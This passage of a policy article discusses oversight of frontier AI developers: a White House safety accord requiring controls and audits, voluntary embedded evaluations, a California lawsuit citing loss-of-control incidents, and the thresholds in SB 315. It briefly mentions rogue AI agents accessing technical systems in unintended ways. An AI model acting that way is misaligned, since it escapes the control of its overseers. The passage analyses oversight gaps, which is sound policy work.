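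The White House accord calls for developers to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the controls should cover training and deployment, and companies should ensure that their models don't access technical systems in unintended ways. That requirement would seem to cover a rogue agent, but it might not cover an employee's forgotten server. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, so companies could differ on whether to include seeded tests.

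The embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced since the accord are also voluntary. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over records that it wouldn't show a voluntary evaluator, but this doesn't create a regular audit.

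SB 315 applies to large developers only if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Cloud providers that only rent out machines and companies that only run other people's models wouldn't need an audit under it. Rules on checking cloud customers' identities don't fill this gap, because they concern who rents the chips. Most operators will therefore test their monitoring only if they choose to or if a customer or insurer asks for it in a contract.
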